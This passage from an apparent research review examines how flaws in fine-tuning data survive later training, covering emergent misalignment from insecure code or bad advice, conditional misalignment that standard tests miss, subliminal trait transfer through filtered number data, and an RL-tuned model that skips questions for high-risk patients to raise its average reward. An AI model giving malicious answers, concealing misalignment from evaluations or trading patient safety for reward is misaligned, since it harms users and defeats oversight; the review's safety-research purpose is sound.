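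This is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can't fill such gaps in general. Each variant was run only once, and both trained on a different reward from the one in the test. Murphy and Saenz didn't try ordinary GRPO on this model, or include more high-risk patients in the reinforcement learning. Misra and colleagues' arithmetic models recovered when the later training covered every damaged problem, so the share of later training that covers the gap probably matters.

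Reinforcement learning can also create a gap that was not in the SFT data. In a second task, on renewing prescriptions, the SFT model asked 2.8 questions on average and scored 0.195 on high-risk patients. After ordinary GRPO, it asked 1.3 questions and scored 0.032 on those patients, while its average over all patients rose from 0.318 to 0.431. Skipping questions gained a little on every patient but lost more on the rare high-risk ones. The test included only seven high-risk patients, but it shows how a rising average can hide the loss of something SFT had taught.

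### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

Some bad examples change a model's behaviour far outside their own subject. In 2025, Betley and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers with security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found the same effect with 6,000 pieces of bad advice on a single subject, such as health, law or car maintenance. The model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Subtly wrong advice had slightly more effect than obviously wrong advice. Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also caused the effect. They argue that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that the quickest way to fit bad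 advice is to imitate a malicious one.

A little further training reversed much of the effect, but not all of it. Wang and colleagues took a model tuned on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced malicious answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, but the model was still more likely to write insecure code than it was after training on secure code. On a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours hadn't returned to their original levels after 180 training steps.

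Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, looked for misalignment that standard tests miss. They asked the same general questions with and without an instruction to format the answer like code. The table shows the share of malicious or otherwise misaligned answers from GPT-4o.

| Training data | Standard questions | With the code format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% good chat answers, mixed | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
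| 90% insecure code, 10% good chat answers, mixed | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| Insecure code first, then 10,000 good chat answers | near 0% | 0.41% |

Mixing in good data hid most of the problem from the standard test but didn't remove it. Training on good data afterwards worked much better, although 0.41% of answers were still misaligned. That is about ten answers out of 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three training runs), compared with none from the untuned model.

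This pattern may arise because the formula for the ideal result applies to each prompt separately. Training on ordinary chat directly changes only the answers to ordinary chat, so any effect on code-like prompts must come through the shared weights. The later training on good data here was more SFT, not reinforcement learning, but Dubiński and colleagues also cite a 2025 case in which misalignment survived RLHF in this conditional form. Some behaviours that researchers deliberately planted in models have also survived safety training.

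Other follow-ups suggest that the effect depends heavily on the details of training. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that it appears late in tuning, after the model has nearly finished learning the narrow task. Stopping earlier prevented it while keeping 93% of task performance on average. With medical data, however, early stopping avoided the related spread of untruthful answers in only 67% of cases. The method in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which suppresses the internal features behind the effect, worked for one epoch but failed with longer training. Repeated passes over SFT data therefore risk causing this effect as well as reducing diversity and factual recall.

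*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that misalignment and its reversal both depend on minor properties of the data. In one experiment, models seemed to become resistant to further changes, largely because answer lengths differed. When the lengths were equalised, the models could again be misaligned and realigned repeatedly, so neither the damage nor the repair seems reliably permanent.

### Traits that pass through filtered data

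In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from training data with nothing visibly wrong in it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything except numbers and tuned a student model on the rest. The student became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student come from the same model, according to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026). *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a likely explanation. The trait shifts the teacher's internal activity in one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it writes. The student learns a similar shift when it is trained to fit those numbers. When the researchers removed this direction from the teacher while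 it wrote the data, the effect almost disappeared. In tests with preferences for 30 colours, *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested how long a trait lasts when each model in a chain trains the next. They tuned three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to prefer owls, using 90 examples each. Each copy then wrote number sequences to train a fresh copy of the original model, which wrote the data for the next, and so on for ten generations.

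When asked to choose an animal, the first teachers mentioned owls every time, the first students in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. The original model never mentioned them in 300 answers. After the first students, the rate fell by only about a tenth with each generation. These rates may not be typical, since Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because an unusually large share of their output passed the filter.

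They also found that a model can have a trait that behavioural tests miss. When they removed the usual system prompt, the tenth-generation models never mentioned owls, but their internal activity was still shifted in the owl direction on every test prompt.

How much this matters for large developers is uncertain. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) argues that the effect comes from the small matrices LoRA adds. Vo and colleagues report that the effect disappeared in that paper's tests when all the weights were trained, and that another team found it reliably only with LoRA-style training. Vo and colleagues also cite evidence that ordinary text, unlike numbers, can carry a trait between different model families.

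Vo and colleagues' chain shows that a trait can survive repeated copying, but each generation started from the original model and had only SFT, so the chain doesn't test whether the trait survives later training. The formula predicts that reinforcement learning on mathematics would leave a preference for owls intact, since the preference wouldn't affect the reward. Developers have good reasons to use the riskiest arrangement, in which the teacher is a trained version of the student itself, because Hou and colleagues found that such a teacher can be better than a stronger model.

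### Checks that are still worthwhile

If reinforcement learning will cover the same problems with a reliable answer checker, removing every wrong solution from the SFT data is a low priority. Fixing flaws that the reward won't correct is more useful.

Gaps in coverage are the easiest flaw to check for. A developer can count the SFT examples for each rare but important type of case, then sample the model several times on such cases to see whether the right behaviour ever appears. Murphy and Saenz recommend this test before reinforcement learning, but their results show that passing it doesn't guarantee that later training will fix the gap. Developers also need to report scores for rare cases separately before and after reinforcement learning, as averages over attempts, because the best of 12 attempts can be excellent when a typical one is poor.

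OpenAI's method is a good example for flaws in habits and style. OpenAI compared the rewards given to answers with and without creature words on the same tasks, which directly revealed the faulty reward. Searching the SFT data for the same words then shows how much of the habit the next model will start with.

Dubiński and colleagues found conditional misalignment even when only 5% of the training data was insecure code, and Wang and colleagues saw internal signs of the malicious character at 5%, before their tests of behaviour showed anything. Reading a random sample can catch bad data at that level. A sample of 100 examples has a 99.4% chance of including at least one bad example if 5% of the data is bad, but only a 63% chance if 1% is. The reader also has to recognise the flaw, so subtle errors call for an expert or a second model. Testing the tuned model with prompts in the style of each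 data source can reveal problems that standard questions miss.

Reading the data won't reveal subliminal traits, so the practical check is to test the teacher model before it generates any examples. Recording which model wrote each example makes it possible to remove a bad teacher's examples later. Using a teacher from another model family reduces the risk, but may lose the benefits of data close to the student's own style.

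Wang and colleagues advise developers to prioritize checking the data used near the end of training. In most recipes, this is preference data and reinforcement learning problems. For models whose training ends with SFT, such as the largest K2-Horizon, it is the SFT data.
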